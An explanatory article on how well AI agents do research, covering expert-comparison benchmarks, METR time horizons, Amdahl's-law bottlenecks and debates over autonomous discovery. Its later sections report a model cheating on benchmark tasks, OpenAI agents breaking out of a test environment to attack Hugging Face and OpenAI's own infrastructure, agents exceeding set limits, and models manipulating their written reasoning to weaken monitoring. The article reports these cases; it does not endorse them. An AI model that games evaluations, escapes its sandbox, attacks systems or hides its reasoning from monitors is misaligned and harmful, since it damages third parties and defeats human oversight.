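The score is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, which means that it would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

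This is strong evidence that a model can now do an important part of research well. The wide interval reflects large differences between tasks. With 24 experts for eight tasks, the best expert attempt at each task was typically the best of about three, so a larger group would have set a higher standard.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months. The two rates can differ this much because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better approach may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

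### What TasteVal leaves out

People had already chosen the problem, and each task came with a fast, reliable score. To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. If Opus 5.5 lost a similar share, it would be about level with the experts instead of well ahead. The experts still had the score, which makes the comparison unfair to the models, and with four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. But we should expect a drop, and most research has no such score.

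Models were also worse than experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. One version of Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It may also have been 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no difference.

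Another model sorted 540 of the submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known methods and a few modified a known method. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% modified one, so the results don't show that people are still needed for invention. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent a new method and get it working.

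Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers an earlier stage of research, judging which proposals are worth pursuing. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and human researchers agree with its preferred answers about 77% of the time. Nobody carries out the proposals to see which one was better, so a model can score well by sharing the experts' preferences, including their mistakes. This weakness matters because experts' ratings of research ideas held up poorly when researchers tested the ideas.

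### Longer tasks and larger budgets

In 2024 METR released RE-Bench, which compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. Agents outperformed the experts on small budgets but fell behind on large ones. METR (2026) has since turned this crossover into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget above which a person achieves more for the money than an agent.

METR measured agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget above which a person would make more progress with the same money. After interviewing two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000. An agent at the top of that range makes training about 1.2% faster for $3,000. The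 apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The estimate of human costs is very rough, and these models are no longer the newest.

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it again may not bring another gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that each generation of agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, as a picker without a ladder can reach only the low apples. Once an agent has found most of those improvements, another run adds little, and the next jump has to wait for a better AI model. On this view, each new generation brings a one-time gain, whereas standard models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

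METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows it well could be much faster.

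We also cannot tell from the horizon whether an agent will succeed at a particular task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By this summer, the test had too few long tasks to measure the models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the test's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these three estimates reliable. Other evidence suggests that agents can handle long tasks when the goal is clear. In April, METR reported that agents had completed coding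 tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports continued rapid progress where a program can check the answer, and weaker results where the work needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. METR's staff design such tests themselves, so they were well placed to judge, although they may also have had particular tastes.

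Choosing a method may not be the hardest part of that judgement. *ASI-Bench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 60 scientific tasks with different amounts of guidance. When agents had to choose their own methods, the best system, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51.6 and no other passed 50. Withholding the method's name lowered the average score only from 29.1 to 26.6. The agents had more trouble turning a method into a complete procedure. In a real project, this means deciding on controls, sample sizes and the order of the steps, which published papers often describe only briefly.

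### The bottleneck formula

Suppose agents speed up a share *a* of a project by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents make 80% of the work ten times as fast, *a* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, and the project becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents did that 80% instantly, the rest would still take a fifth of the original time, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

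Here are two invented projects that need the same desk work. The second also has to grow cell cultures.

| Stage | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, coding, analysis and writing | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Choosing the question and checking the result | 4 days | 4 days |
| **Computational project, total** | 20 days | 5.6 days |
| Growing cell cultures | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Laboratory project, total** | 80 days | 65.6 days |

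The computational project becomes 3.6 times as fast, but the laboratory project only 1.2 times. In the laboratory project, agents speed up work that takes up only 20% of the time, so the project can become at most 1.25 times as fast, however good they are at coding and writing. A computational project is limited in the same way if it depends on a training run that takes weeks.

Choosing better experiments would help the laboratory far more. If an agent needed half as many rounds of cell culture, the project would take 35.6 days, making it 2.2 times as fast. This is why it matters whether TasteVal's result carries over to fields outside AI research, and whether agents learn from the results of gene screens.

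The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but agents can add to it. If the agent's code is so long that choosing and checking take eight days instead of four, the computational project takes 9.6 days and is only 2.1 times as fast. Even without extra checking, choosing and checking grow from 20% of the project to 71%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

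Agents can still help a laboratory that has to wait for cells to grow produce more results, even though each one takes almost as long as before. If the researcher's own work falls from 20 days per project to four, they can supervise up to five times as many projects, provided there are enough incubators and staff.

If AI really has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, and the formula describes that research reasonably well, agents must be speeding up at least half of the work. With a smaller share, even infinitely fast agents could not double the pace.

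### How much more could agents take over?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The argument for expecting it is that agents have improved quickly at almost every measured part of AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in real AI laboratories as on their eight tasks. If the apple-picking argument is right, progress would come in jumps and the trend would predict it poorly.

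King thinks these systems will support scientists for now. He says people are still better at some things, such as understanding how experiments behave in practice and telling important questions from those that are merely easy to work on. But he also thinks the individual parts of science can already be automated, and that the main remaining problem is combining them. The field's stated goal is a system that makes Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and he says progress is ahead of schedule.

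Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that combining language models, tools and experiments is not enough for autonomous discovery. They accept that agents are useful collaborators and can work autonomously in mathematics, where a program checks the answer within seconds. But they give four reasons to doubt that agents can do the same in the natural sciences, using the search for solid battery electrolytes (materials that carry charge between a battery's electrodes) as their example.

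The first limit is that people choose the problem. Software can propose materials that conduct well, but people must decide whether poor conductivity, instability or difficult manufacturing is limiting batteries. Tools that need a number to optimise also draw researchers towards questions with a measurable target. Second, the papers that models learn from leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical skill of laboratory work. Third, training models on human preferences pushes them towards familiar answers, so they may keep proposing the same well-known families of electrolyte. Finally, most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction rather than a long investigation that changes direction.

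Bisht and colleagues tested the third point by asking 12 models to propose new hypotheses that extended published papers. For materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of about 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with only 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten different models. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. So a laboratory that consults several models gets less variety than it might expect. But the study compared models only with each other, and ten scientists who had read the same paper might also have had similar ideas.

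AssayFormer succeeded after training on complete records of past gene screens, which supports the point about missing failures. Bisht and colleagues recommend a public register in which AI systems record every hypothesis before testing it, so that failures become training data.

Bisht and colleagues' case against better scaffolds is weaker, because it relies on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, and scaffolds such as EpiCompass have since improved results. They also say that current agents have no way to feed physical results back into the models that made the predictions. Even at Ginkgo, GPT-5 received the measured yields only in its prompt.

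In biomedicine, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues write that agents still need to be able to reason about one problem for days or months, test their hypotheses with software, in laboratories and eventually in clinics, and learn from results that are few, late and noisy. They describe the evidence for the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. They propose that the AI system continually review its hypotheses against new results and record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose which experiments to run. Agents would then do the work that can continue around the clock, and people would make the decisions where mistakes would be most serious.

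Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, expect a similar division to last. They think AI systems will excel at ideas within reach of existing knowledge, which include most published research, while people reframe problems and decide which results matter. Their historical examples include Einstein, but very few human scientists do work of that kind either. If their account is right, agents could still take over much of what scientists do now.

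### Working with less supervision

Suppose an agent makes the right decision 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It has a 90% chance of getting through five decisions without a mistake, but only a 36% chance of getting through 50. If a person reviews the work after every five decisions, a mistake wastes a few steps at most. If the first review comes after 50, the agent may have built most of the project on an early mistake. So an agent can be reliable enough for an intern's job but far too unreliable to run a research programme alone.

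Mistakes can also do damage before anyone reviews them, especially when an agent controls laboratory equipment. Jimenez and colleagues recommend explicit limits on what an agent may do, complete logs, and points where a person must approve the next step. They consider instructions in ordinary language too weak a safeguard because agents have already exceeded the limits people set.

Kahn reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment this summer and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered in July that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

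Automating AI research carries a further risk of its own. It can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If an agent misjudges a safety test or introduces a subtle flaw into the training data, the next model may inherit the problem and then help build its own successor. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume safety research will keep pace with the models' abilities.

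OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. According to Kahn's account of his essay, the newest models can manipulate that reasoning, and can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. In the formula, monitoring is part of the work that agents do not speed up, and it may take longer as they become more capable. As a reason to continue quickly, he says smarter models may be needed to defend against dangerous ones. But those models would also have to be trustworthy, and he says no laboratory has solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.
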